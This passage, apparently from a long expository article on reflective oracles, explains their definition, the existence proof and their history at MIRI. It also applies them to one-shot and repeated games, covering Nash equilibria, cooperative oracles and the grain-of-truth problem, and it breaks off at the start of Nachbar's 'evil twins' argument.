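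Wyeth and colleagues describe a method that extends each of these three solutions to a complete reflective oracle, so reflective oracles are not unique. The method starts with a set of programs that query the oracle only about one another, fixes consistent answers about them, and then fills in the answers about all other programs. R queries the oracle only about itself, so R alone forms such a set. In a game, the choice of oracle can determine which equilibrium the players reach.

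A more elaborate liar program, S, could test whether the oracle is answering at random. S queries the oracle about itself twice at threshold 1/2. It outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 if both are 0. If the answers differ, the oracle must be choosing at random, which it can do only when S outputs 1 with probability exactly one half. S then always outputs 1, in an attempt to move its probability away from one half. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, S outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². By the same reasoning as for L, this must equal one half, so x is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The two answers differ in about 41% of runs and are both 0 in about 9%, so S still outputs 1 exactly half the time.

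### How the oracle avoids the contradiction

The diagonal program D from the earlier argument queries a predictor about D's output, then does the opposite of the prediction. D can also query a reflective oracle, but then the argument no longer leads to a contradiction.

One reason is that the oracle forecasts a probability instead of a move. D can falsify any forecast of a definite move by making the other move. It cannot falsify a forecast of one half this way, since that forecast is correct if D plays each move half the time.

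D can still reverse the oracle's answer to a single question, but doing so makes D's probability of outputting 1 equal to the threshold in that question. The definition guarantees a particular answer only at other thresholds. If D uses the threshold 0.3, the oracle always answers 1 at 0.29 and 0 at 0.31. Its answer is random only at 0.3, the one threshold D asks about. Reversing the answer at 0.29 would take a different program, whose probability of outputting 1 would be 0.29.

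The forecast does not show what the liar will do on a particular run. The liar always outputs the opposite of the answer it receives, but another program that asks the oracle the same question gets an independent answer. With a threshold of one half, that answer matches the liar's half the time, so it gives no information about the liar's move. If the oracle gave every caller the same random answer, anyone could ask the liar's question and work out the liar's move.

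An ordinary deterministic program that halts with output 0 or 1 has a probability of either 0 or 1 of outputting 1, so one oracle query at threshold 1/2 is enough to determine its output. This works for every diagonal program written to defeat an ordinary predictor, because such a program does not query the oracle.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

These examples involve one program at a time. A reflective oracle has to answer infinitely many questions, including questions about programs that query the oracle about one another, and it is not obvious that any set of answers satisfies all the conditions. Repeatedly correcting a guess may not produce such a set. For the liar with threshold one half, suppose we guess that the oracle always answers 0. The liar then always outputs 1, so the corrected answer is always 1. With that answer, the liar always outputs 0, so the next correction returns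 to the first guess.

Fallenstein and colleagues instead prove that some set of answers already counts as a correction of itself. Wyeth and colleagues give a more detailed version of the proof, which also covers programs with more than two possible outputs. For outputs 0 and 1, it works as follows:

1. **The candidates.** A candidate consists of two tables of numbers between 0 and 1. The first, "query", gives the probability of answering 1 to each question (M, p). The second, "eval", gives a supposed probability that each program M outputs 1. A program here includes the current contents of its tapes, so after one step of computation it counts as a new program. There are countably many entries, and the candidates form a cube with one dimension for each. The average of two candidates is also a candidate, so the cube is convex. It is also compact, which means here that every sequence of candidates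 has a subsequence in which each entry converges.
2. **Correcting the answers.** Given a candidate, the corrected query entry for (M, p) is 1 if eval(M) > p and 0 if eval(M) < p. If the two are equal, it can be any number from 0 to 1.
3. **Correcting the forecasts.** The corrected eval entry for M depends on M's next step. If M moves to a state N, the entry is eval(N). If M flips a coin, it is the weighted average of eval for the two resulting states. If M queries the oracle, it is again a weighted average, with the weights taken from query. If M halts, the entry is 1 for output 1 and 0 for output 0, and it can be anything for any other output.
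4. **Non-empty and convex.** The rules restrict each corrected entry either to a single number or to the whole interval from 0 to 1. At least one correction therefore always exists, and the average of two permitted corrections is also permitted.
5. **Closed graph.** Suppose a sequence of candidates converges, and a sequence of their corrections converges too. The limit of the corrections must then be a permitted correction of the limit candidate. This holds for eval because its rules only copy and average numbers. For query, suppose the limit of eval(M) is greater than p. Then eval(M) is greater than p from some point in the sequence onwards, so the corrected answers from there on are all 1, and so is their limit. The same argument works below p, and at p every value is permitted.
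6. **The fixed point.** Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in the infinite-dimensional form that Ky Fan published in 1952, states that under these conditions some candidate is one of its own corrections.

We still need to show that eval gives the true probabilities for this candidate. Induction on the number of steps shows that, for every T, eval(M) is at least the probability that M outputs 1 within T steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within T steps. If M always halts with output 0 or 1, the two bounds meet as T grows, so eval(M) equals P(M = 1). The rule in step 2 is then the definition of a reflective oracle.

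Step 2 shows why the oracle must be allowed to randomize at equality. If the rule required the answer 1 there, the correction for the liar would jump from 1 to 0 at x = 1 − p, and no x strictly between 0 and 1 could be its own correction. Because the rule permits every value at that point, x = 1 − p can be its own correction.

Leike and colleagues point out that this proof is non-constructive, meaning it shows that a reflective oracle exists but not how to find one. They also prove that an ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle in the limit.

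### Programs that may never halt

The definition above covers only programs that halt with probability 1. The proof also shows that eval(M) lies between P(M = 1) and 1 − P(M = 0) even if M may run forever.

Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and runs forever with probability 0.2. The oracle then has a cutoff q from 0.5 to 0.7. It answers 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q, and it may answer at random when p equals q. If q is 0.6, the oracle answers as if M output 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, which divides the missing 0.2 equally between the two outputs. If q is 0.5, all of the missing probability goes to output 0.

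Kusum calls the resulting distribution the completion of M. A program can find it by repeated halving, as before. If the program queries the oracle at exactly q, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to q from above or below. The search uses M's code without running M, so it works even if M never halts.

Leike and colleagues use a looser definition, which in this example lets the oracle answer at random for any p between 0.5 and 0.7. The search can then end at different points on different runs, so they define the completion as the average of these endpoints. Wyeth and colleagues call an oracle with a single cutoff a "step reflective oracle" to distinguish the two versions.

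The oracle cannot divide the missing probability completely arbitrarily, because the rules for eval link the programs. If M's next step leads to N, both have the same completion. If M first flips a fair coin to choose which of two programs to run, its completion is the average of theirs. Leike and colleagues note that this consistency is especially important for a universal machine that runs all the others.

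Completion always produces a forecast, even for a program that never produces an output. The contrarian that searches forever for a proof of its own move never plays heads or tails, but the oracle still assigns a probability to each. Wyeth and colleagues also point out that two programs with identical behaviour can have different completions, for example if neither ever halts.

### Why this is not a halting oracle

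The oracle answers questions about every program, but this does not by itself solve the halting problem. To test whether an ordinary program A halts, we could write a program M that runs A and then outputs 1. If A halts, M outputs 1 with certainty and the oracle answers 1 at threshold 1/2. If A runs forever, M has no output, so its cutoff can be anywhere from 0 to 1 and the oracle may still answer 1, which means that an answer of 1 does not show that A halts.

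Querying a reflective oracle at threshold 1/2 solves the consistent guessing problem described earlier for ordinary deterministic programs. The oracle can also handle programs that query it, because its answers may be random.

Leike and colleagues prove that no single program can use every reflective oracle to decide whether ordinary programs halt. Suppose there were such a program, T, that gave the right answer with probability above one half. Asking the oracle about T at threshold 1/2 would make the answer certain. Now take a reflective oracle that is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to its answer probabilities. The guesses alone are not enough to determine when they are close to the right value, but a halting test is. A program that searches for a later guess far from the current one halts exactly when such a guess exists, so if it never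 halts, the current guess is close.

A new kind of liar could use T to estimate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a question about this liar, instead of asking the question. An estimate within 1/3 would be enough. The new liar would output 0 if the estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise. Nothing in this process is random, so its output would be certain, and the oracle would have to answer correctly with certainty. But the liar would output the opposite of that answer, so T cannot exist. The original liar leads to no contradiction because it receives only a random answer, not the probability behind it.

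The theorem concerns methods that work with every reflective oracle, but some reflective oracles contain the answers to the halting problem. Wyeth and colleagues show that if a program never halts, the oracle can complete it in any way. We could therefore take a program that loops forever and choose its cutoff q so that the nth binary digit of q is 1 if the nth ordinary program halts and 0 otherwise. A program with access to this oracle could read off the digits by repeated halving.

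Even this oracle cannot decide halting for programs that use it, because a program could ask whether it loops forever, then loop forever if the answer is no and halt if it is yes (Fallenstein 2015, *Multibit reflective oracles*). Random answers do not help, because a halting oracle must always be right.

### Where the idea came from

Reflective oracles developed from work on a problem in logic. Alfred Tarski's undefinability theorem of 1936 shows that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". In 2013, Paul Christiano proposed a probabilistic way around this. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, he brought the idea, including its use of a fixed-point theorem, to a week-long workshop with Marcello Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute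 (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, hosted the workshop. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

Christiano's reflection principle concerns a system that assigns probabilities to sentences, including sentences about those probabilities. If the system gives a sentence a probability strictly between a and b, it must be certain that the probability lies strictly between a and b, but it need not be certain of the exact value. A reflective oracle has a similar limitation. Its answer is guaranteed when it compares a program's probability with a higher or lower number, but not when the two are equal.

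Fallenstein (2014), in *Topological truth predicates*, combined this principle with the mixed strategies of classical game theory. The motivation was the ideal of a perfect Bayesian agent, which is supposed to know everything that happens in each world it considers possible. An agent cannot know this about a world that contains other agents of the same kind, for the same reason that two players of Matching Pennies cannot predict each other. Fallenstein solved this by letting the answers to questions about the world be random, like the moves in a mixed strategy. The existence proof uses the kind of fixed-point theorem usually used to prove that Nash equilibria exist.

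This first version used the language of set theory and assigned a number to each suitable pair of sentences that could not both be true. The number was 0 if the first was true, 1 if the second was true, and could be anything from 0 to 1 if neither was. The definition of a reflective oracle follows this pattern, with "the probability is below p" as the first sentence and "the probability is above p" as the second.

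In a comment on the post, Christiano suggested a presentation using oracle machines, which he thought more people could follow. He had discussed one with Scott Aaronson in March 2013 and worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April. Their oracle took a program M and a whole number n, and returned a number within 1/n of the interval from P(M = 1) to 1 − P(M = 0). Fallenstein developed a version with yes-or-no answers, but at first it was useful only for programs that halt with probability 1 however the oracle behaves.

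*Multibit reflective oracles*, from January 2015, removed this restriction by introducing completion, which treats every program as if it produced output forever and fills in what is missing when the program stops. Its oracle answers whether a program's output begins with a given string of bits, with the meanings of 0 and 1 reversed from the later paper. Herreshoff showed that a single-bit oracle is just as powerful, and *single bit reflective oracles are enough* returned to that simpler form. In April 2015, MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* announced the paper by Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano and a companion paper on predictors that are part of the world they predict.

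## One-shot games between agents that share a reflective oracle

Fallenstein and colleagues used the reflective oracle to build a player that works out the consequences of its actions in a world that may contain other players of the same kind. The player does this by asking the oracle a single question.

### An agent that makes one query

The world is a program W that simulates the agent and its surroundings and returns a description of what happened. If the agent is uncertain about the laws of physics or the current state of the world, W samples one of the agent's hypotheses, with the probability the agent assigns to it, and then runs it. The agent's decision process, A, is a part of W that outputs action 0 or 1.

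The agent follows causal decision theory, so it needs to know what each action would cause. Fallenstein and colleagues represent this with a second program, W(a), which is the same world with the output of A replaced by a. For a robot, this means overwriting the signal that leaves its decision-making component and simulating what follows. A utility function assigns each outcome a rational number from 0 to 1, and U(a) is the expected utility of W(a)'s outcome.

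Running both versions of the world many times to estimate U(0) and U(1) could lead back to the endless loop of mutual simulation, so the agent instead uses a program E, which works as follows:

> Run W(1) and W(0), and let u(1) and u(0) be the utilities of the two outcomes. Output 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and otherwise output 0.

The difference u(1) − u(0) lies between −1 and 1, so adding 1 and halving the result always gives a valid probability. The agent passes E's code to the oracle with the threshold 1/2, without running E itself, and plays the oracle's answer, so A is O(E, 1/2).

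Suppose action 0 earns the agent $20 and action 1 earns it $15, with utilities of 0.8 and 0.6. E then outputs 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.8 + 1)/2 = 0.4. This is below 1/2, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent gets the $20.

In general, E outputs 1 with probability (U(1) − U(0) + 1)/2, which leaves three cases.

| Expected utilities | Probability that E outputs 1 | Answer a reflective oracle must give | Action that maximises expected utility |
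|---|---|---|---|
| U(1) > U(0) | above 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| U(1) < U(0) | below 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| U(1) = U(0) | 1/2 | either, at random if need be | either |

The last two columns always agree, so the agent maximises its expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on the query (E, 1/2).

An agent could also use many queries to estimate U(0) and U(1) and then choose the larger. Wyeth and colleagues point out that this fails when the two are equal, because no estimate is precise enough to establish a tie. The single query at 1/2 also handles ties, which matter because players in a mixed equilibrium are indifferent between their actions. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then compares the winner with the third, and so on.

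### Several agents and the Nash equilibrium

The same construction works when the world contains several such agents. Let F be the program that turns the actions of n agents into an outcome. For agent i, the program W(a) runs F with agent i's action set to a, and gets every other agent's action by running that agent. Each agent has its own utility function and its own program Eᵢ, and plays O(Eᵢ, 1/2). The programs refer to one another circularly, which the self-reference theorem allows. They all halt as long as F does, because running an agent takes only one call to the oracle.

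Now let sᵢ be the probability that agent i plays 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on all the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2):

1. In a Nash equilibrium, each player gives positive probability only to actions that maximise its expected payoff against the others' strategies.
2. When Eᵢ runs the other agents, they play 1 with exactly the probabilities they have in the real game. The oracle answers each call independently, so their moves are independent too, as Nash equilibrium requires.
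3. Agent i's expected utility for an action is therefore its expected payoff from that action in the game.
4. By the result for a single agent, agent i plays only payoff-maximising actions exactly when the oracle is reflective on (Eᵢ, 1/2). Applying this to every agent gives the theorem.

Every reflective oracle thus produces a Nash equilibrium. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle, provided that the payoffs are rational numbers and depend only on the players' moves. To construct such an oracle, we use the equilibrium probabilities as its answers to the queries (Eᵢ, 1/2). By the theorem, these answers are reflective, and they stay so whatever the oracle answers elsewhere, because the programs Eᵢ use it only to find the players' moves. We then hold these answers fixed and repeat the existence proof for all other queries. The conditions of the fixed-point theorem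 still hold because the fixed answers are constants.

Taylor had first argued for this link between oracles and equilibria in an online comment, as she noted in *Probabilistic Oracle Machines and Nash Equilibria*, written under the username jessicata (2015). Leike and colleagues later extended it to games with many rounds, for players who know the game and one another's strategies. Their equilibrium is also subgame perfect, meaning each player would act optimally even in situations that never arise in play.

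### A lopsided game of Matching Pennies

In the following version of Matching Pennies, player 1 still wants to match but prefers two heads to two tails.

| | Player 2 plays heads | Player 2 plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1/2, 0 |

Let heads be action 1, and let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. Player 1 expects y from heads and (1 − y)/2 from tails, so E₁ outputs 1 with probability (3y + 1)/4. Player 2 expects 1 − x from heads and x from tails, so E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

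The oracle's answers determine x and y, and they must also be correct given x and y. Suppose x is above 1/2. Then E₂ outputs 1 with probability below 1/2, so the oracle must answer 0 to player 2, and y is 0. E₁ then outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so the oracle must also answer 0 to player 1. This makes x equal to 0, a contradiction. If x is below 1/2, the same steps give y = 1 and then x = 1, also a contradiction. So x is 1/2, which means the oracle answers player 1 at random. It may do this only if E₁ outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which requires y = 1/3.

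Both queries satisfy the reflectivity condition at these values, since E₁ outputs 1 with probability (3 × 1/3 + 1)/4 = 1/2 and E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. An oracle that answered both queries with a fair coin, as in ordinary Matching Pennies, would not be reflective here, because E₁ would output 1 with probability 5/8 and the oracle would then have to answer 1 to player 1 every time.

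Player 1's lower payoff for two tails changes player 2's odds but leaves player 1's at one half, because each player's odds have to make the other player indifferent. Player 1's payoffs therefore determine the answers player 2 receives from the oracle. Neither agent calculates these odds or contains an instruction to randomise. Each makes one query, and all the randomness in their mixed strategies comes from the oracle.

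Fallenstein and colleagues compare this to self-ratification, which James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss in connection with causal decision theory. An action self-ratifies if it still looks best after the agent considers what choosing it reveals about the world. In ordinary Matching Pennies against an accurate predictor, flipping a coin self-ratifies, but settling on heads does not, because the mismatcher should then expect the matcher to play heads too and would wish it had chosen tails.

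### Where the agents defect, and where the oracle decides

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, let cooperation be action 1. The payoffs used so far run from −1 to 3, so we add 1 and divide by 4 to fit them between 0 and 1. Defection was better by 1 whatever the opponent did, and is now better by 1/4. Each player's E therefore outputs 1 with probability (−1/4 + 1)/2 = 3/8. This is below 1/2, so every reflective oracle answers 0. Both agents defect, even if they are exact copies, because W(a) changes one agent's move and leaves the other's unchanged. Two FairBots, which cooperate when they can prove that the opponent will, do better.

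In other games, the result depends on which oracle the agents have. Suppose two people want to meet, either at the station (action 1) or in the park (action 0). Each gets 1 if they meet at the station, 1/2 if they meet in the park, and 0 if they miss each other. If the other player goes to the station with probability y, a player's E again outputs 1 with probability (3y + 1)/4. Three different sets of oracle answers are consistent.

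| Probability that the oracle answers 1 to each player | Probability that each E outputs 1 | Expected payoff to each player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Both players run the same code in all three cases and would prefer the first. But the definition of a reflective oracle does not favour that case, and the players cannot influence which oracle they get.

*MIRIx Stanford report* describes a May 2015 workshop at which Taylor and others looked for oracle counterparts of stricter equilibrium concepts. One was trembling-hand perfection, which roughly requires strategies to remain sensible when every player has a tiny chance of acting at random. This requirement would not rule out the worse equilibrium here, because going to the park remains the best reply as long as the other player goes to the station less than a third of the time.

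### A foundation without special players?

Fallenstein and colleagues present their theorem as a foundation for game theory in which players are not special. That description fits how an agent models the world. The agent has no list of players, and it makes the same query whether its world program contains a coin, a thermostat or another agent. It could even be unsure whether it has an opponent. The only part of the world it must single out is its own output, because W(a) has to specify where the action a goes.

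The theorem is less successful at explaining why players reach an equilibrium. In classical game theory, a player needs correct beliefs about the others' strategies, and if there are several equilibria, all the players must expect the same one. Here the players get both from the shared oracle. Suppose one of the people trying to meet had an oracle that always answers 1, and the other had one that always answers 0. Each oracle would be right about a match between two of its own users, but the first person would go to the station and the second to the park, and both would get a payoff of 0.

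Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a "critical" assumption, one they find hard to justify. They suggest it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. They also see no convincing reason for a player whose strategy is private to play a Nash equilibrium. Someone who has seen an opponent usually choose rock in rock-paper-scissors might sensibly choose paper instead of randomising.

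The theorem shows that an agent does not need a separate theory of players, but coordination now depends on the oracle. This is still progress for games with only one equilibrium, where every reflective oracle gives the same result. Games with more than one equilibrium still require a choice of which oracle to assume.

### Correlated answers

An ordinary reflective oracle answers each call independently, so the two people who want to meet cannot use it as a shared coin toss to choose a place. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* removes this limit by drawing the whole table of answers at random. Each possible answer must then be correct about the distribution of tables conditional on that answer. These distributions correspond to correlated equilibria, in which a random device recommends a move to each player and no player gains by ignoring the recommendation.

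An average of two reflective oracle distributions is also a reflective oracle distribution, but an average of two ordinary reflective oracles may not be reflective. For example, under an equal mix of the first and last rows of the table above, the players always meet, half the time at each place, and their expected payoff is 3/4. *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map* adds that the set of correlated equilibria depends on the payoffs in the way Kakutani's fixed-point theorem requires.

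The construction covers only a finite set of programs that provably halt, and a program's question cannot depend on the distribution of its own answer, which rules out the liar paradox. It also doesn't produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is better whatever the device recommends.

### Agents that look for joint improvements

Doing better than mutual defection requires a different agent. *Reflective oracles and superationality* proposes several, named after the idea that players who reason alike can expect to reach the same conclusion. They aim for Pareto optimal outcomes, where no available alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off.

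The simplest of these agents, LP (for "locally Pareto"), queries the oracle to estimate both players' current probabilities to within a tiny error δ. If a small change in both players' strategies would benefit both, LP shifts its own strategy slightly in that direction, by a fraction ε much larger than δ. Otherwise it plays the probabilities the oracle gave for it.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and the oracle's answers indicate that two LPs each cooperate with probability 0.5. Both would gain from more cooperation, so each would cooperate with probability 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.505. The oracle's answers would then be wrong by far more than δ, which is impossible for a reflective oracle. The answers are consistent only if the players have no joint improvement left to make, so the players end up at, or very close to, a Pareto-optimal outcome.

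LP is easy to exploit. It cooperates almost all the time even against a program that always defects, because more cooperation by both would still raise both payoffs. A second version, neLP, defects whenever its expected payoff falls below the payoff it could guarantee itself. It almost always defects against a defector, and two copies of it still reach a Pareto-optimal outcome that is no worse for either than mutual defection. A designer can set the agent's threshold higher than this minimum, but if two agents' thresholds are too high for any outcome to meet both, they defect.

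The search for small improvements can also get stuck. In a stag hunt, a player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who hunts stag gets 4 if the other does too and 0 otherwise. If both hunt stag with probability p, each expects 4p² + 3(1 − p). This falls from 3 to about 2.4 as p rises from 0 to 3/8, then rises to 4 as p approaches 1. Two LPs can therefore settle on hare. An agent willing to raise its own probability of hunting stag to 3/4, at a loss, would lead an LP to the better outcome, but it could end up with an expected payoff of only 3/4 against a program that always hunts hare.

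A simpler agent, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its opponent's. According to *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, no general decision theory seems to recommend NicerBot, and it is not a best response to itself. If it adds 0.01, it always cooperates with an opponent that cooperates 99% of the time, so that opponent can defect the other 1% of the time without making NicerBot cooperate any less. The post sketches replacements that behave like FairBot and PrudentBot, using a prediction of the opponent's move together with the opponent's own prediction, and so on. It leaves the connection to reflective oracles as an open task.

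### Cooperative oracles

Another approach is to choose a better oracle. In *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant (2017) introduced joint work on this idea with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates with exactly the probability that the other does. Every shared probability from 0 to 1 is then consistent, and a cooperative oracle would select 1. Such an oracle selects only among outcomes that the players' programs allow, so our two friends would both go to the station, but the causal agents would still defect.

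A further *Cooperative Oracles* post turns this into a bargaining procedure. Each player has a "fair set" of outcomes that it does not consider exploitative. This set must consist of the fixed points of a continuous response to everyone's strategies, or of a set-valued response that meets the conditions of Kakutani's theorem. The theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome is fair to everyone. Such outcomes form a compact set, so we can choose those that are best for player 1, then the best of these for player 2, and so on. The result is Pareto optimal among the outcomes that are fair to everyone.

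The post's examples use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2:

- If each player objects only to cooperating more than the other does, both cooperate with certainty and get 1.
- Suppose each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other 0.8, and insists that the other lose 0.1 for every 1 by which it falls short of its own share. The best outcome acceptable to both gives each about 0.77, so their disagreement costs them something but does not lead to mutual defection.
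- If player 2 always cooperates and player 1 objects only to cooperating more than player 2, every probability of cooperation by player 1 is fair and Pareto optimal. The procedure does not say which to choose.

When this is applied to all programs at once, every outcome is Pareto optimal. For every program with a utility function, there is another with the opposite one, so any change makes some program worse off. One spectator who wants the two prisoners to do badly is enough to cause this. *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* therefore takes account of which programs depend on which. The prisoners' utilities and fair sets refer only to each other, so the procedure settles their game first and keeps the result fixed when handling the spectator.

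This always works for finitely many players. With infinitely many, the chain of dependence between players may never end, in which case there is no group to settle first and there may be no optimum. The post instead accepts limits of optimal outcomes and proves that these exist.

A reader pointed out that the notion of dependence is too crude. If the spectator has to give a bonus of 10⁻¹⁰ to one of the prisoners, everyone depends on everyone, and the procedure again permits any shared probability of cooperation, although the prisoners should still ignore the spectator. Garrabrant agreed but had no solution. He also called the question of what a player should count as fair "still wide open".

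Garrabrant stopped the series before the planned post on the definition and existence of cooperative oracles because a coauthor intended to write a formal paper. When a reader later asked about it, he referred them to Diffractor, a pseudonymous researcher who had continued the work. *Strategy Nonconvexity Induced by a Choice of Potential Oracles* (2018) reports that the existence proof carries over to actual reflective oracles. The harder step was to show that, for any equilibrium of the players' strategies, some reflective oracle makes them play it. The available proof assumed that each player's strategy changes continuously with the others' probabilities, but a best reply in Matching Pennies jumps from heads to tails.

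A counterexample shows why this assumption is hard to remove. Player A flips a fair coin, and player B asks the oracle whether A's probability of heads is above or below 1/2. Because the probability is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random. If the answer is 0, B plays move 3. If it is 1, B asks again and plays move 1 if the second answer is 1 or move 2 if it is 0. When the oracle answers 1 with probability x, B plays moves 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities x², x(1 − x) and 1 − x. Setting x to 1/2 gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) and setting it to 1 gives (1, 0, 0), but no x gives the average of the two. The set of B's possible responses is therefore not convex, so it does not meet the conditions of Kakutani's theorem.

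For individual games, *Distributed Cooperation* describes a procedure for finding the kind of Pareto-optimal equilibrium a cooperative oracle would select. It attributes the idea to earlier work at MIRI.

### Treating one's own choice as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a more recent proposal, changes the decision theory. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat their choices as evidence about what similar agents will choose. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on the agent taking it.

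Suppose an agent in our original Prisoner's Dilemma assigns probability r to its opponent making the same choice it does. Its expected payoff is 2r − (1 − r) = 3r − 1 if it cooperates and 3(1 − r) if it defects, so it cooperates when r is above 2/3. For an exact copy, r = 1, so the agent cooperates. The paper defines an "embedded equilibrium" as a stable pattern of play that is optimal when players take their true similarities into account, and offers it as a counterpart to the Nash equilibrium.

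This reasoning works only for an agent that is uncertain about what it will do. If two copies knew the exact probability with which their shared program cooperates, and the oracle answered each of them independently, neither copy's move would be evidence about the other's. The agents in the paper have this uncertainty because they start with beliefs about a wide range of possible worlds, including the programs they might be running.

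## Repeated games between players who do not know each other's strategies

In the one-shot games above, each agent's model of the world contained the other agents' code, so the oracle could account for how they would play. Players without that code can still learn about one another if they play repeatedly. Economists often defend Nash equilibrium by arguing that players who do not start in equilibrium will reach one through experience.

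Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a theorem of this kind. In their setting, the same game repeats forever and every player sees every move. A strategy gives the probabilities of a player's next move after each possible history of play. Players discount the future, so a payoff in the next round might count for 0.9 times as much as the same payoff now. Each player knows its own payoffs and starts with a belief, a probability distribution over the others' strategies. It updates this belief by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it. The players do not need to know one another's payoffs or assume the others are rational.

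The theorem requires each player's belief to contain a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. The players' forecasts then become accurate, and play eventually comes close to that of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only its own strategy. This holds for every positive ε, although reaching this point may take longer when ε is smaller.

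### What a small prior weight guarantees

Suppose a player gives the opponent's actual strategy a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The player's belief then dominates that strategy, meaning that the belief gives any sequence of moves at least 2⁻¹⁰ times the probability that the strategy gives it.

If the opponent always plays heads, for example, the product of the probabilities the player assigns to heads in each round never falls below 1/1,024. The player can therefore assign heads a probability of one half or less in at most ten rounds, however long the game lasts.

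For opponents that randomise, we can measure each forecast by its log loss in nats, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual move. By dominance, the player's total loss exceeds that of someone who knows the opponent's strategy by at most 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 nats. When there are two possible moves, a forecast that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.02 nats to the expected loss. Even in a game that never ends, the player therefore makes such forecasts in at most about 347 rounds on average. A prior weight of 2⁻²⁰ would only double these limits.

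The player may never learn the opponent's whole strategy, because two strategies can differ only in situations that do not arise. The player may therefore have false beliefs about how the opponent would respond to a move the player never makes. Kalai and Lehrer show that an equilibrium still exists with nearly the same course of play, in which the opponent would respond as the player expects.

### A class that works and one that does not

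We can satisfy the condition if each player assigns positive probability to every strategy in some class, and the class also contains the strategies the players actually use, which are best responses to their beliefs. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class that contains the best responses to beliefs over its own members.

A small example uses the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A grim-trigger strategy cooperates before some round t and defects from then on, but if either player defects earlier, it defects forever afterwards. The class contains one such strategy for every t, and one that never defects first. It contains its own best responses:

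1. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best response is to do the same.
2. Until then, a player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. Whatever it decides, the resulting strategy is in the class.

With the earlier payoffs, waiting one more round before defecting lowers a player's payoff in the current round by 1, whatever the opponent does in that round. It raises the player's payoff in the next round by 3 if the opponent cooperates in both rounds. With a discount factor of 0.9, this gain is worth 2.7 now, so waiting is better if the probability of the gain is above 1/2.7, or about 0.37. Suppose a player starts with a weight of one half on the strategy that never defects first. Mutual cooperation never lowers this weight, so the player never defects first either, and two such players cooperate forever. A player who is almost certain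 that the opponent will first defect in round 10 defects in round 9.

Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit for tat to the class destroys this property. After a defection, a player's best response may be to cooperate again before the opponent does, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat, but no strategy in the enlarged class does this.

*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives an example from Matching Pennies with a class of three strategies: always play heads, always play tails, and flip a fair coin in every round. A player who gives weight to all three should adapt to its opponent's moves. One best response for the matcher is to copy the mismatcher's first move in every later round, and one for the mismatcher is to play the opposite of the matcher's first move in every later round, but neither strategy is in the class.

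Suppose the matcher starts with heads and the mismatcher with tails. From round 2 on, both play tails, and the matcher wins every round. The mismatcher has seen heads followed by a long run of tails, which rules out "always heads" and "always tails", so the mismatcher is certain that the matcher is flipping a fair coin. Given that belief, every move is equally good, and the mismatcher has no reason to stop playing tails. Both players have followed Bayes' rule and played best responses, but the mismatcher never learns to predict the matcher.

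Adding these responses to the class only makes the best responses to the larger class more complicated. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, so no belief can give positive probability to each member. For any forecasting method, a version of the diagonal program always plays a move to which the forecast gives a probability of at most one half, so every forecast about it is off by at least one half.

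The set of computable strategies is countable, so a belief can give positive probability to every one. But no program can list programs for all of these strategies while leaving out every program that sometimes fails to return a move. If one could, another program could use the list to compute a strategy that differs from every entry. A belief that covers all the computable strategies is therefore not computable. Nachbar proves that in Matching Pennies, no computable strategy is even approximately a best response to such a belief throughout the game.

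### Nachbar's evil twins

Nachbar's 1997 theorem covers many other classes of strategies. It assumes that the players' classes are similar, and that relabelling the moves of a strategy in a class gives another strategy in that class. It also assumes that for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic strategy that uses only moves the randomising one might make. Under these assumptions, in games such as Matching Pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no belief lets a player both learn to predict every strategy in the opponent's class and have a best response in its own class.

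*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003; journal version 2005) explains the proof in terms of "evil twins". For Matching Pennies, it works as follows:

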